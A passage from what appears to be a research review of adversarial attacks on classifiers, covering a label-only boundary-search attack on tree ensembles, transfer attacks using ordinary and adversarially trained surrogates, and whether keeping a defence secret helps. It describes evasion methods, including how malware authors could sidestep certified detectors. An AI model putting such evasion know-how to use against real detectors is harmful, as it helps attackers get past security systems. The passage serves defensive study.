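Even if the owner could prevent good surrogates, an attacker could still search for evasive inputs by querying the forest directly. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that finds the decision boundary using only labels. It changes influential features until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the distance between the last correctly labelled input and the first mislabelled one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as long as the label stays wrong.

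The attack succeeded on 95.9% to 100% of inputs to forests across five datasets, and the results for XGBoost were almost the same. It took an average of 3.6 to 10 iterations on these models, but one iteration can require several queries. The attack also chooses features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Estimating these values for a hidden model requires either many more queries or a surrogate, and the paper doesn't account for either. Its results therefore don't show whether a strict query limit would stop the attack.

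Some of the successes may not be model errors either. In one dataset, the task is to predict which way a balance will tip from the weights on it. Another describes finished games of noughts and crosses. Moving a weight or changing a square can change the correct answer, so the new prediction may be right. The credit-card data are more relevant. The success rate against the forest on those data was 95.9%, but the results table doesn't show how large the changes were.

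### Whether to reveal the defence

Attackers may also benefit from knowing how the owner has hardened the model. Fenaux and colleagues studied this with nine transfer attacks and 181 image classifiers. The table shows the targets' error rates on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, under one of the strongest attacks, a many-step version of FGSM.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
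|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| Hardened | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The attack works best when the surrogate matches the target. If the attacker wrongly assumes that a hardened target is ordinary, the target's error rate is about 14 percentage points lower than if the attacker assumes it is hardened. But the attacker can often guess correctly whether the target is hardened. In this table, hardening the model helps the owner whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so a sensible attacker will expect a hardened target.

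Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of secrecy by comparing a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the owner's choice first. Seeing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by at most 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, it gained nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Hardening the model therefore mattered far more than keeping the owner's choice secret, provided that the attacker chose sensibly.

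Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, also found that hardened image models make good surrogates. They trained 36 types of network adversarially and tested transfer between a selection of these and their ordinary versions. Hardened targets were 48.1% accurate against attacks built on ordinary surrogates, but only 13.2% against attacks built on hardened ones. An owner who publishes a hardened model may therefore be helping attackers evade other hardened models.

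The two studies disagree about ordinary targets. Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates were also more effective against these targets, reducing accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues usually found hardened surrogates much less effective. One possible reason is that Awad and colleagues let each pixel change four times as much as Fenaux and colleagues did on ImageNet. The two studies also used different attacks.

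These findings may not hold for tree ensembles. Both studies used image networks as surrogates and targets, and adversarial training may have led those networks to rely on similar visual features. A forest with robust splits learns by choosing thresholds, so its weak points may not resemble those of an adversarially trained network. But adversarial training can make a network smoother, and Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on smoother surrogates transferred better to several types of model. An owner could test this by attacking a GROOT forest through an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, using the same data and budget.

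Secrecy also helps less when an attacker can easily try again after a failed attempt. A malware author who doesn't know whether a detector is hardened can build a surrogate for each case and submit one file made with each. A certificate doesn't rely on secrecy, but revealing its norm and budget would show an attacker which changes it doesn't cover. If a detector is certified only against small L∞ changes, for example, a malware author would know to try adding function calls instead.
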